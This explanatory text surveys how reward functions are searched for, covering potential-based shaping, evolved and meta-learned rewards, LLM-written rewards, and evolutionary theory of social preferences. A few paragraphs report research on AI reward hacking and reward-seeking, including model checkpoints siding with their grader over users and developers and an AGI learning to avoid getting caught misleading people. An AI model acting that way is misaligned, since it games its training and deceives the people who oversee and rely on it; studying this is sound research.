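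The far-sighted animal would have found the large food unaided. With the landmark reward, it can visit the landmark at steps 3, 5 and 7 and eat the large food at step 10, for a total of 16. But it can get 18 by continuing to visit the landmark until step 19, for nine visits in all, so it does that and never eats.

A smaller landmark reward would have suited both animals. The short-sighted one reaches the large food with any reward between 1 and 5. The far-sighted one still eats if nine visits are worth less than three visits plus 10, which requires a reward below about 1.67. But rewards of 1.5, 2 and 4 would score equally well in a search that used only short-sighted animals. Selecting an instinct in weak learners therefore doesn't show how a stronger learner will behave with it.

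The landmark reward treats a means of getting food as an end in itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix means with ends, because people's beliefs about how to reach their goals distort the rewards they specify. Social drives might fail in a similar way. Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* considers the possibility that human honesty and helpfulness rely on a balance of power, which would not exist between people and a far more capable AI.

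### Added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Engineers have run into the landmark problem in practice. Sorg recounts how Randløv and Alstrøm gave a simulated cyclist a small reward for riding towards a goal. Because there was no penalty for riding away, the cyclist rode in circles.

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell identified the class of added rewards that avoids this. It starts from a potential Φ, which assigns a number to every state. The added reward for moving from state s to state s′ is:

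F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. If we add up these rewards over H steps, discounting as usual, all the terms in the middle cancel:

total added reward = γᴴΦ(final state) − Φ(first state)

The first state is the same for every policy, so its term is too. The other term approaches zero in a long discounted lifetime, and it is zero in a short one if Φ is zero wherever the lifetime can end. The addition then changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. In general, only additions of this potential-based form are guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

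In the landmark world, we could let the potential be the number of steps to the right of the starting point. With no discounting, the animal then gets 1 for each step to the right and −1 for each step to the left. The short-sighted animal walks right until it can foresee the large food. The far-sighted animal gains nothing by pacing back and forth, because the rewards cancel. Both eat the large food. (The potential is not zero at the end of life here, but the difference is too small to change the best plan.)

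Sorg proves that if a learner's only limit is how far ahead it can plan, some potential-based reward works as well as any other. The ideal potential is the true value of each state. But this value depends on where food is, so animals can't inherit it if food moves between lifetimes.

There are other reasons why evolved rewards need not be potential-based. Selection depends on the fitness of actual learners, regardless of what an ideal learner would do with the same reward. Some limits need rewards that aren't potential-based, such as the bird's lasting reward for neglected actions. The penalty in the dark room helps because it steers the agent away from the ideal route. A potential-based reward depends only on where a path starts and ends, so it can't correct planning errors that arise along the way. In Sorg's Othello experiments, a more flexible reward did better than a potential-based one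 when the planner looked 16 moves ahead, but not when it looked 32 ahead.

### Fitting desires to the reward too closely or too loosely

The far-sighted animal starves because its plans fit its reward function perfectly. Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) calls this over-sculpting and treats it as one of two opposite dangers for an AGI that learns as he thinks the brain does. In such an AGI, one algorithm learns facts about the world and another updates desires according to reward. The longer the second algorithm runs, the more closely the desires match the reward function, including its mistakes. If human approval is part of the reward, for instance, the AGI may come to want to force people to approve.

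Stopping updates to the desires at some point is an obvious remedy that leads to under-sculpting, where the desires depend on what the agent happened to learn first. They may also rest on a concept such as "human flourishing", whose meaning can shift as the agent's understanding grows. In the landmark world, an agent that practised over many lives and stopped updating after its first few meals of large food might never start pacing at the landmark, but it would also keep walking to the same place after the food had moved. Stopping early also doesn't guarantee a good desire. Byrnes expects an AGI to learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because people react when they catch it misleading them.

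Byrnes thinks human compassion avoids some of this problem by updating selectively. He hypothesises that the brain learns to recognise other people only when innate cues, such as a face or a voice, indicate that someone is present. What it has learned still operates when the person is absent, so betraying a distant friend feels bad even if nobody will find out, and getting away with it doesn't erase the feeling. One reader objected that for most of history few people minded slavery, even when they saw the suffering every day. Byrnes offers no general solution.

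Researchers have begun to measure whether training language models has a similar effect. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking (earning reward in ways the designers did not intend) from reward-seeking (reasoning about what would earn reward and acting on it). The far-sighted animal does both, whereas a well-known game-playing agent that spun its boat in circles only hacked its reward, because it had no concept of reward to reason about.

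Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a training run and taught each that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions sided more with the grader. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried and failed to replicate the effect in the open model Olmo 3, so the tendency may depend on how developers train a model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for why traits become more common during training. It predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests the same. If the prediction holds, broadly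 trained learners are the most likely to exploit a flaw in an inherited reward.

### Running the search again

One reply is that the outer search can start again whenever learners improve. If the animals in the landmark world were far-sighted, the search would soon reduce or drop the landmark reward. Natural selection does something like this continually, because brains and drives evolve together. Sorg, Singh and Lewis go further in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, with a method that adjusts the reward function during the agent's life.

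This reply is good in principle, but repeating the search takes a lot of computing time. In the experiment with worms and fish, a reward function consisted of only three numbers, and Sorg tried 39 values for each, for 59,319 candidates in all. Testing each candidate for one lifetime of the longest length would take about 3 billion steps, and a better planner needs more computing time for every step. Adjusting the reward during life avoids restarting, but the agent then needs a running measure of its true fitness, and an animal can't observe how many of its offspring will survive. The search also involves testing rewards that fail. Starving animals do no harm in a simulation, but a powerful agent already at work in the world could do a great deal of harm before anyone corrected its reward.

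Moreover, a new search selects for fitness, so it may not preserve the instinct. Suppose the inherited reward were for other people's happiness instead of visits to a landmark. If stronger learners no longer needed that reward, or did worse with it, the search could remove it, even if it was the part we wanted to keep. As a lone learner becomes more like the unlimited agent, the theory gives less reason for it to have any reward except fitness.

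This holds only for an agent on its own. The argument's first premise takes the environment as given, but other agents can respond to what someone wants. For example, thieves may avoid a person who would chase them even at a loss, so a taste for revenge could benefit even an unlimited agent. Sorg left such cases for future work. The opponent in his Othello experiments never changed its strategy, which reduced the game to a single-agent problem.

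## Methods for searching over reward functions

Exhaustive searches like the one in the boxes experiment soon become impractical as parameters are added. With five values for each parameter, seven parameters make 78,125 candidates and ten make almost 10 million. Researchers have therefore built outer loops that test a small part of the set and use the results to decide what to test next. Some imitate evolution, some follow gradients, and the newest use a language model to write the reward function. The choice of method affects how quickly a search finds a particular drive, and may determine whether it finds it at all.

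### Evolving reward functions as programs

Genetic programming is a kind of simulated evolution in which the population consists of small computer programs. In a search for rewards, each program takes in facts about the agent's situation and returns a number, which the agent receives as its reward. The search goes as follows:

1. Generate a population of random programs.
2. Give each program to newborn agents, let them live in a range of environments, and average their fitness.
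3. Select the programs with the highest averages.
4. Produce a new generation by making random changes to these programs or combining parts of them, then return to step 2.

In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) searched for reward functions for the hungry-thirsty task with PushGP, a genetic programming system whose programs can in principle express any computable function. When the programs received only the agent's hunger and thirst, the best one led to higher fitness than the best reward function from the 2009 exhaustive search. Both searches used the same information, but the programs could return any number, while the exhaustive search was limited to values on a preset grid.

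Niekum then also gave the programs the agent's position, which led to slightly higher fitness. The larger search space slowed progress only until about the tenth generation. Adding two or four random numbers as distractors also slowed the search relatively little. These results are encouraging for anyone who doesn't know in advance which facts a drive should depend on, although four distractors are few compared with everything an animal can sense.

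Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, found that searching over reward functions helped slightly in an unchanging environment and more when the environment changed or the agents had short lives. This fits the view that added rewards make up for a learner's limits, since a short life and a changing environment both leave the agent less time to learn.

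The output is a formula, so in principle we can read it to see what the agent is rewarded for, but evolved programs tend to collect parts that do nothing, which makes them harder to read. Niekum's two-page paper doesn't include any of its evolved programs. Step 2 takes the most computation, because each life gives the search only one number, its final fitness.

A high fitness score doesn't prove that the agent learned anything from its reward. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) describes a search for reward signals that would lead an agent to win, lose or cooperate at the video game Pong. After 2 million steps, an agent with one of the best signals for losing had lost 1,328 points, while an agent with a signal that taught it nothing significant had lost 1,366.

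### Evolving rewards while the agents learn

Training every agent from scratch is impractical if each one needs hundreds of thousands of games to become competent. Population-based training avoids this by changing the rewards while the agents learn. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) explains how the best-known example, DeepMind's capture-the-flag system, worked.

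Teams of two had five minutes to capture the other side's flag as often as possible. An agent rewarded only for the result of the match learned nothing, because it took 4,500 actions for each result. The researchers therefore let each agent receive rewards for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up the flag, getting tagged by an opponent, or seeing a teammate capture the flag. An agent's reward function was a list of 13 numbers, one for each kind of event.

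The 30 agents played with and against one another. From time to time, the system used their ratings to estimate how often a team of two copies of one agent would beat two copies of another. If the estimate favored one agent strongly enough, the weaker agent copied the stronger one's neural network, 13 reward weights and learning settings. Each copied reward weight or learning setting then had a 5% chance of changing by 20% in either direction. After such a change, the agent played 1,000 games before any further changes.

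Over about 450,000 games, the agents' reward for picking up the opponents' flag started large and later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opposing capture both doubled. Midway through training, the agents often followed a teammate, but they later mostly stopped. Towards the end they defended their home base more often, which is consistent with the larger penalty for opposing captures.

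In a version of the game without opponents, which tests how well two teammates work together, agents with evolved reward weights captured 23 flags per match. Agents that differed only in using the game's standard points as rewards captured 14. With both evolved rewards and a better memory system, agents captured 37, and in the full game they won more often than strong human players.

The thirteen reward weights are easy to interpret, and searching over them adds little computation to training the 30 agents. That training took a lot of computation, however, with 1,920 processes running games in parallel. The result also isn't quite an optimal reward function in the sense of Singh and colleagues. Agents inherited skills along with their rewards, so the final weights suited agents that already knew how to pick up a flag. Those weights might not be enough to teach an agent with no experience,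 as an instinct must.

Other evolutionary simulations dispense with an explicit fitness score and let agents reproduce and die.

### Following the gradient of fitness

Evolution makes random changes to the reward function and keeps those that raise fitness. A gradient method instead calculates which small change would raise fitness fastest. This is harder than ordinary gradient learning because the reward function affects fitness only through the agent's behavior.

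The online method of Sorg and colleagues handles this for an agent that plans. The agent's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as "just ate" and "has not tried this action lately". The agent scores each action by planning a fixed number of steps ahead, then usually picks an action with a high score. Because it picks partly at random, a small change in a weight causes a small change in the probability of each action. The method updates the weights after every step:

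z ← βz + ∇ log μ(a)

θ ← θ + αrz

Here θ is the list of reward weights, μ(a) is the probability of the action the agent took, r is the true task reward (the fitness gained on that step), α is a step size, and β is a number below 1 that makes older actions count for less. The gradient, ∇, is how much the quantity after it would change if each weight rose slightly. The variable z is therefore a fading record of which weights made the agent's recent actions more likely. When the bird eats a worm, the weights that helped lead it there go up. The method computes the gradient by adding up the features the agent expects to meet along its plans, which takes little more computation than planning itself.

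Sorg and colleagues tested this on the bird that can always see the worm. As in their other experiments, a different reward helped only birds that couldn't plan far enough ahead, and most of the gain came within 5,000 steps. In another test, the bird's model of the world left out the walls between the corridors. The method still found rewards that led to the best possible behaviour, but it took more than ten times as long, and birds that planned further ahead learned more slowly.

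The second result depended on a very flexible reward function, a table with a separate number for every action in every situation. This table can specify every action the agent takes, so the search may find an inherited behaviour instead of a drive. This is less likely with a reward function based on a few general features, but birds with that kind of reward function fell short of the best behaviour when they planned fewer than three steps ahead.

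In *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, Dabney and Barto (2010) calculated the gradient for an agent that learns instead of planning. After each lifetime, their method works backwards from the last step, tracing how every reward affected the agent's later estimates, choices and fitness. Starting from random rewards in the hungry-thirsty task, the method needed more than 100 lifetimes to find a reward function almost as good as the one from the exhaustive search. This took minutes, compared with hours for exhaustive or evolutionary searches.

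Gradient methods are fast, but they lead only to a local optimum, a reward function that no small change can improve, even if a very different one would be better. Dabney and Barto found many local optima in the hungry-thirsty task. An agent that never ate provided no gradient, so they had to change its rewards at random until some agent found food.

### The policy moves, then the reward moves

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, made the gradient approach work with large neural networks. Their agent contains one network for its policy, with parameters θ, and another for its intrinsic reward, with parameters η. The two take turns:

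θ′ = θ + α ∇θ J(task + intrinsic)

η′ = η + β ∇θ′ J(task) × ∇η θ′

J is the expected return from the rewards in brackets, and α and β are step sizes. The first update moves the policy in the direction that increases task reward and intrinsic reward together. The second update multiplies two factors. One is how much the task return would rise if the new policy parameters changed slightly, and the other is how much those parameters would have changed if the intrinsic reward had been slightly different. Their product, the meta-gradient, shows how to change the intrinsic reward so that learning from it produces a policy with a higher task return.

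In an invented example, an agent chooses between two doors. The right door gives a task reward of 1 and the left door gives 0. The probability of going right is 1/(1 + e^−θ), and θ starts at 0, so the agent is equally likely to pick either door at first. The intrinsic reward for going right is η, which also starts at 0. The step sizes for updating θ and η are both 1.

- The agent goes right and receives 1 + η = 1. The policy update multiplies this by 0.5, the rate at which the log probability of going right increases with θ. So θ′ is 0.5, and the probability of going right is now 62%.
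- If η had been higher by a small amount, θ′ would have been higher by half that amount. The second factor is therefore 0.5.
- At θ′ = 0.5, the expected task reward rises by about 0.235 per unit of θ′. This is the first factor.
- The product is about 0.12, so η rises from 0 to 0.12. The next time the agent goes right, it receives 1.12.

The intrinsic reward now favours going right because doing so helps the agent learn something useful faster. If the right-hand door had given a task reward of −1, the same calculation would have made η negative.

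Zheng and colleagues tested the method on 15 Atari video games, and it outperformed an agent with only the task reward in every game. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because they plotted its best result from 24 combinations of settings for each game but left the other agent on its default settings. They also tested the method on five simulated bodies that learn to move, including a humanoid and a four-legged "ant", with the task reward given only once every 20 steps. The added reward improved performance in four cases and worsened the ant's.

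In another test, the policy received only the intrinsic reward. The agents still learned to move, and in three of the five cases they did about as well as with both rewards. The reward network had therefore learned what the task required and wasn't just encouraging exploration.

The search takes little compute, since it needs only one training run and a second network about as large as the first. But the learned reward function is hard to interpret. For the Atari games, it was a network with three convolutional layers that took the last four screens as input. The researchers could plot the average reward for each action and show that it varied with the situation, but these plots don't show what the agent had learned to find rewarding.

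### Rewards learned over whole lifetimes

The 2018 method improves a reward function during a single agent's life, so it doesn't look for anything a newborn could inherit. In their later paper, Zheng and colleagues trained one reward network across many lifetimes, each beginning with a random policy. They also gave the network a memory of everything that had happened in the agent's life so far, including the task rewards it had received. They used four small grid worlds, each with something that stays the same in every lifetime and something the agent has to find out:

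| World | The same in every lifetime | Differs between lifetimes | What the learned reward encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | There is one invisible goal | Where the goal is | Visiting new places until the agent finds the goal, then going straight back to it |
| Random ABC | Object B is never good and C is never bad | How much A, B and C are worth | Trying A and C once each, then repeating the better one |
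| Key-Box | The agent needs a key to open any box | How much the three boxes are worth | Fetching the key, then finding the best box |
| Non-stationary ABC | A and C swap values every 250 episodes | Whether A or C is good first | Becoming less committed to the better object just before a swap |

In the first world, the search produced curiosity without any built-in notion of novelty. This curiosity was more useful than the hand-designed versions in the comparison, which kept encouraging exploration after the agent had found the goal. In Key-Box, agents with only the task reward never learned to open a box, because the key itself gave no reward. In the last world, the learned reward turned negative a few episodes before each swap, which made the agent's choices more random and helped it adapt.

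These rewards worked for agents with different controls as well as for other kinds of learner. The researchers reversed the agent's controls, so that "left" moved it right and "up" moved it down, and in another test added four diagonal moves. New agents still learned well from the old reward function, because it depended on where the agent ended up and not on which action took it there. A rival method, RL², which passes on a whole trained policy network, did better than the learned reward when nothing changed but poorly when the controls were reversed.

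The search ran 64 lifetimes at once and updated the reward function 200,000 times. Even for Empty Rooms, which has only four rooms, this works out to roughly half a billion steps.

The reward network's memory makes it less like an instinct. In one run of Random ABC, A was worth 0.2 and C was worth 0.1, and after the agent had tried both, the reward function favoured A. The reward network had stored the two values, whereas in an animal we would expect them to be stored as learned values, separate from the reward function. A taste for sweetness, for example, doesn't record which tree had the best fruit. The search found a drive combined with part of a learning system, and removing the memory made performance much worse.

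### Rewards written by language models

A language model can start the search with sensible programs, whereas genetic programming starts with random ones, nearly all of them useless. Eureka, a system by Ma and colleagues for training simulated robots, popularized the approach in 2023. They gave the language model GPT-4 the code of the robot's environment and a description of the task. GPT-4 wrote several reward functions, the system trained an agent with each, and GPT-4 then improved the best one using statistics from the training. The final rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

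Wei, Shan and Li (2025), in *LERO*, extended this kind of search to groups of agents. The language model writes reward functions that mix two parts:

reward for agent i = αᵢ × individual part + (1 − αᵢ) × team part

The individual part depends on the agent's own contribution, and the team part depends on the whole group's performance. The system briefly trains a group with each candidate reward function and selects the best ones. It then gives the language model their code and results and asks for new versions, so the language model performs the mutation and crossover.

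In one test, agents had to spread out to cover as many landmarks as possible. With MAPPO, a standard learning algorithm for teams, coverage rose from 24% under the original reward to about 75%. In a second task that required more communication, coverage rose from 23% to 83% with the VDN algorithm. All six combinations of task and algorithm improved, by 38% to 261%.

Rewards account for only part of this, because the language model also rewrote what the agents observed, for instance by calculating distances for them. When Wei and colleagues changed only the reward and skipped the repeated revisions, MAPPO's coverage in the spreading task rose by 33%. VDN did worse in that task, and a third algorithm, QMIX, did not improve in the other task.

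Rewards that a language model writes as ordinary code are the easiest to read. One such reward combined a penalty for distance from the landmarks with a bonus of 10 for coming within 0.1 units of one, the same distance at which the task's own score counts a landmark as covered. The language model probably took this number from its instructions or the environment's code, so this part of the reward is close to the fitness measure. Readable rewards can still produce poor behaviour, such as the unnatural walking and crawling in the 2026 comparison of these systems. Training the agents takes most of the computation, because the language model works only between training runs.

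### Searches that change the learning rule instead

Some of the most successful outer loops don't change the reward function. DiscoRL (Oh et al., 2025) searches for a rule for updating the agent, which still gets its reward from the score of the game it plays. The rule is a neural network that takes in the agent's experience and produces targets for the agent's predictions and action probabilities. It matched or beat the best human-designed rules on Atari and other games.

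Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested the DiscoRL rule with partners that were also learning. In a cooperative cooking game, agents trained with the rule scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners. MAPPO agents scored 18.49 with their usual partners but 2.99 with unfamiliar ones. The experiment didn't change what the agents were rewarded for, so the result concerns how they learn to cooperate and doesn't show that they came to value cooperation.

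### How the method shapes the finding

Many social drives harm an agent at first and benefit it only much later, if at all. Gradient methods are weakest in these cases. Suppose an agent loses 1 unit now by giving food to a neighbour, and the neighbour begins to return the favour only after 20 policy updates. The 2018 method follows the effect of a reward through a single policy update, so it would capture the loss but none of the benefit, and would reduce any reward for giving.

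The later method of Zheng and colleagues follows the gradient through only five updates, since following it through thousands would take too much computation. To compensate, it learns to estimate how much task reward the rest of the agent's life will bring. This helped, as performance was worse in three of the four worlds when they judged rewards by a single episode instead of the whole lifetime. But the estimate has to be learned from experience, so it won't reflect the benefit of giving if few agents in earlier lifetimes kept giving long enough for their neighbours to respond. So when a search with a short window finds no reward for helping others, this is weak evidence that natural selection would find none.

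Evolutionary searches that score whole lifetimes don't have this problem. Population-based training has a milder form of it, because it copies whichever agents are performing best at the moment. Jaderberg and colleagues list this greediness among its limitations.

The list of things a reward can depend on may matter even more. For the capture-the-flag agents, the researchers included three kinds of success by a teammate in the list of 13 events and gave each a positive starting weight. The search changed weights by 20%, which can make a positive number larger or smaller but never negative. The agents' reward for a teammate's capture of the flag looks like pleasure in someone else's success, but the researchers built it in, and the search could only adjust its size. Similarly, the formula in LERO includes a team part from the start, so the search did not discover the reward for the group's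 success.

A neural network that takes in the whole screen avoids such a list, but it is hard to tell which drives the network contains. Researchers would need to test it as they might test an animal, for example by changing only what happens to another agent and checking whether the reward changes. None of the experiments with reward networks described here included other agents, so they don't show whether social rewards would appear.

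Language models bring a different bias, because they are trained on human writing about sharing, fairness and revenge. If a model generates a penalty for inequality, the idea may come from that writing rather than from anything in the simulation. Selection can show that the penalty works, but not that a search without human ideas would have found it. This problem is especially relevant to Cleanup and Harvest, two shared-resource games in which researchers have searched for rewards that make agents cooperate.

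One could check whether the inequality penalty is already in the first generation of reward functions, which the language model writes before receiving any results. If it is, the search didn't discover it. One could also describe the game in neutral terms, without words such as "share" or "player", and see whether the penalty still appears. A penalty that evolved from random programs would be much stronger evidence, provided that the programs had access to other agents' outcomes and nobody had specified how to use them.

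## When selection favours valuing others' outcomes

Even a perfect search will find a reward for other agents' success only if that reward raises fitness. Biologists and economists have worked out when this happens in simple games, and their results predict what an outer loop should find.

In a simple social dilemma, two agents meet once and each decides whether to help the other. Helping lowers the helper's fitness by 1 unit and raises the partner's by 3. Whatever its partner does, an agent is better off by 1 if it doesn't help, but if neither helps, each gets 0 instead of the 2 they would get if both helped.

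Suppose an agent's reward is its own payoff plus w times its partner's payoff. If helping lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, helping changes its reward by 3w − 1, so it helps if w is above 1/3. Now suppose helpers are rare and a helper's partner is another helper with probability r. A helper always loses 1 and gains 3 with probability r, so its expected fitness is 3r − 1. Non-helpers almost always meet each other and get 0, so helping spreads if r is above 1/3. If r is 0.2, a helper's expected fitness is −0.4 and helping dies out, while if r is 0.5, it is 0.5 and helping spreads.

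Both thresholds equal the cost divided by the benefit, but w describes what the agent wants and r describes whom it meets. Selection acts on w only through behaviour. An agent with a w of 0.34 and one with a w of 5 both help every time, so they have the same fitness. Selection in this game can therefore keep w above 1/3 but can't determine its value more precisely.

Situations with varied costs and benefits would narrow down the weight. The fittest agent helps exactly when r times the benefit exceeds the cost. An agent with weight w helps when w times the benefit exceeds the cost, so only w = r gives the right decision every time. An agent with a w of 5 would accept a cost of 4 to give its partner a benefit of 1, which selection would disfavour at any r.

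### Hamilton's rule and a test with robots

The condition that r times the benefit must exceed the cost is Hamilton's rule, which the biologist William Hamilton published in 1964 to explain altruism between relatives. His r is relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings. But anything that brings carriers of the same trait together, such as offspring settling near their parents, has a similar effect, and the general term for this is assortment. When helpers are no longer rare, r is the probability that a helper's partner is a helper minus the probability that a non-helper's partner is one.

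In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) tested the rule on simulated robots. Groups of eight robots had 60 seconds to push food items to the white wall of a small arena. Each of a robot's 33 genes set one connection weight in its neural network. The network set the robot's wheel speeds and determined whether it kept the value of each item it delivered, c, or gave it up so that the other seven robots would share a benefit, b.

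The researchers set relatedness at about 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 by putting clones in the same group. They combined these levels with five ratios of c to b, and evolved 20 separate populations of 1,600 robots for 500 generations under each of the 25 combinations. Sharing became common in every combination where relatedness exceeded c/b. When the two were equal, robots shared about half of their items, as they had at the start, but populations differed far more from one another than in the other treatments. We would expect this if selection favoured neither more nor less sharing, so that the level of sharing changed by chance.

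The test was demanding because derivations of the rule usually assume that each mutation has a small effect, and many of the robots' mutations had large ones. When the researchers mutated evolved robots from two of the treatments, more than 40% of the mutations changed a robot's foraging performance by over a quarter. However, the test was made easier by the fact that the value of a shared item did not depend on how many others were sharing, whereas in nature it often does.

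A second simulation, *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, paired robots either with clones of themselves or with random partners. Clones evolved to help each other often. Robots with random partners helped less than they would have by accident, which means they actively avoided helping.

The robots in Waibel and colleagues' test didn't learn during their lives, so evolution selected the act of sharing rather than a desire for others to eat. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether selection would put such a desire into a reward function.

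### Selecting preferences instead of behaviour

In 1992, the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed what became known as the indirect evolutionary approach. In this approach, each agent inherits a preference, which can be any ranking of the possible outcomes. Agents meet and play an equilibrium, in which each does what is best by its own preference given what the other does. Their actual payoffs, which may differ from what they wanted, then determine how many offspring inherit each preference. A preference is evolutionarily stable if a small group of newcomers who behave differently always does worse than the residents.

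This is an outer loop around an inner loop, with the preference as the reward function and the payoff as fitness. The main difference from the searches described so far is that the inner loop is perfect. In Güth and Yaari's example, players knew each other's preferences, and a taste for reciprocity was stable.

Stability depends heavily on whether agents can see each other's preferences. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) compares the possibilities, and *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018) reviews its results. If preferences are hidden and agents meet at random, agents in a stable population behave as if they cared only about their own payoffs. In the helping game, a rare helper loses 1 at every meeting and almost never receives help.

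Now suppose agents can see each other's preferences, and a few mutants value mutual help at 5 instead of 2 but otherwise care only about their own payoffs. A mutant expects no help from a selfish agent and gives it none. It can safely help another mutant, because both prefer mutual help (5) to exploiting the other (3). If mutants make up 1% of the population and help each other, they average 0.02 while selfish agents get 0. Mutants gain this advantage even though they meet each other no more often than chance, because they help only each other. Simply weighting the partner's payoff would not work here, because an agent with a weight w above 1/3 also helps selfish partners.

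Dekel and colleagues show that, in general, when preferences are visible, a behaviour can be stable only if it gives the highest payoff when both agents adopt it. In the helping game, that behaviour is mutual help.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. Dekel and colleagues found that even a small chance of seeing a partner's preferences perfectly can upset equilibria that would be stable if preferences were hidden. *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (Pardo, 2017) showed that if the signal about a partner's preferences is almost uninformative, every strict equilibrium (one in which any change of action would lower the agent's payoff) remains stable, however often agents receive the signal. Occasional accurate information about a partner's preferences can therefore affect stability more than constant vague information.

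### Asking what would happen if everyone did the same

With hidden preferences and random meetings, selection favours selfish behaviour. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, kept preferences hidden but added assortment. Their candidates included altruism, spite, a dislike of inequality and any other continuous preference. The one that came out as stable was:

(1 − k) × own payoff + k × the payoff if everyone acted alike

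The second term is what the agent would get if its partner made the same choice. An agent with k = 0 is selfish, and one with k = 1 follows something like Kant's rule of acting only as you could want everyone to act. The stable value of k equals the degree of assortment.

In the helping game, helping changes the first term of such an agent's reward by −(1 − k) and the second by 2k, for a total change of 3k − 1. The agent helps if k is above 1/3, just as an altruist helps if w is above 1/3, so this game can't distinguish the two.

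Altruism and the moral preference can lead to different choices when a job needs two people. Suppose turning up costs 1, and each person gains 3 if both turn up but nothing if only one does. An altruist who expects its partner to stay at home will stay at home too, whatever the value of w, because turning up alone helps nobody. With the moral preference, an agent who expects the same still changes its reward by 3k − 1 by turning up, so it turns up if its k is 0.5.

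This protects a population against newcomers, although it looks wasteful. If all the altruists stay at home and r is 0.5, a rare mutant that always turns up meets its own kind half the time and averages 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, while the altruists get 0. Agents with a k of 0.5 would already be turning up, so this mutant would have no advantage over them. Alger and Weibull likewise explain their general result by saying that the residents already do whatever would benefit a rare mutant most.

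In other games, behaviour depends on the exact value of k. In Alger and Weibull's example of a prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 7 and a lone cooperator 2. Agents never cooperate if k is 1/4 or less and always cooperate if it is 2/3 or more. Between those values, their probability of cooperating rises with k.

The result is disputed. In *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*, Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020) found a counterexample to the central theorem and a way to repair it. But they showed that the theorem fails if agents can settle into equilibria where they choose at random or play different roles. They concluded that if random choices are allowed, any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism.

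Theorists agree that assortment favours cooperative behaviour, but they disagree about the motive behind it. This matters when designing a search, because an outer loop whose candidate rewards contain only weights on others' payoffs can't find the moral preference. That preference depends on what would happen if the partner acted the same way, not on how the partner actually fares.

### Preferences as commitments

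Visible preferences can also benefit the agents that have them, because other agents respond to them. Suppose one agent, the proposer, must split 10 units with a partner by offering it either 5 or 1, and both get nothing if the partner refuses. A selfish partner would accept 1 rather than get nothing, so a selfish proposer who foresees this offers 1. But if the partner visibly hates unfair offers enough to refuse them, the same proposer will offer 5. The partner's distaste for unfairness raises its payoff from 1 to 5 without it ever having to refuse an offer.

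A visible distaste for unfairness can benefit even an agent that reasons perfectly, as a taste for revenge can. A selfish partner may say it will refuse an offer of 1, but the proposer knows that the partner will do better by accepting once the offer is made. If the distaste is hidden and rare, proposers still offer 1, and a partner that has the distaste refuses and gets 0.

In *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, Güth (1995) similarly argued that mutants with a built-in incentive to retaliate can have more reproductive success, even though retaliation seems pointless once the damage is done.

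Concern for a partner can also work as a commitment. In one model that Alger and Weibull review, which involves no assortment, an agent that puts in effort x while its partner puts in effort y receives (m − x)x + sxy, where m is a positive constant and s measures how much each agent's effort adds to the value of the other's. If s is 0.5, the stable reward function gives a weight of 0.75 to the agent's own payoff and 0.25 to its partner's. An agent that visibly cares about its partner works harder, which makes it worthwhile for the partner to work harder too, and the agent gains more from its partner's extra effort than it loses through its own. If s is −0.5, each agent's effort reduces the value of the other's, and the weights are 1.25 and −0.25, which is a form of spite.

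When there is assortment and agents can see each other's preferences, the stable weight on a partner's payoff equals r if neither agent's effort changes what the other gains by working harder. The weight is higher than r if their efforts reinforce each other and lower if they interfere. Alger and Weibull suggest that people who hunted big game in teams may therefore have evolved more altruism than people who gathered scarce food. This is speculative, but it illustrates how an outer loop could find different social rewards in two games with the same assortment.

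Visible commitment also rewards bullies. Suppose two agents compete for something worth 4. If both fight, each gets −1; if both yield, each gets 2; if only one fights, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Selfish agents fight each other two-thirds of the time and average 0.67. An agent that others can see will always fight gets almost 4 while such agents are rare, because everyone else yields. If the population contains only selfish agents and committed fighters, it settles at 10 fighters in every 13 agents, and both types average only 0.15.

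### Which assumptions learning agents break

These predictions rest on several assumptions, although not every model needs all of them:

1. Each agent does what is best by its own preference, given what others do.
2. Behaviour settles down before selection acts.
3. Mutation can produce any relevant preference.
4. Preferences are either visible or hidden, and no agent can fake one.
5. Agents do not choose their partners, and the rule for pairing them is fixed.
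6. The population is very large.
7. The payoffs of the game affect reproduction only by adding to or subtracting from fitness.

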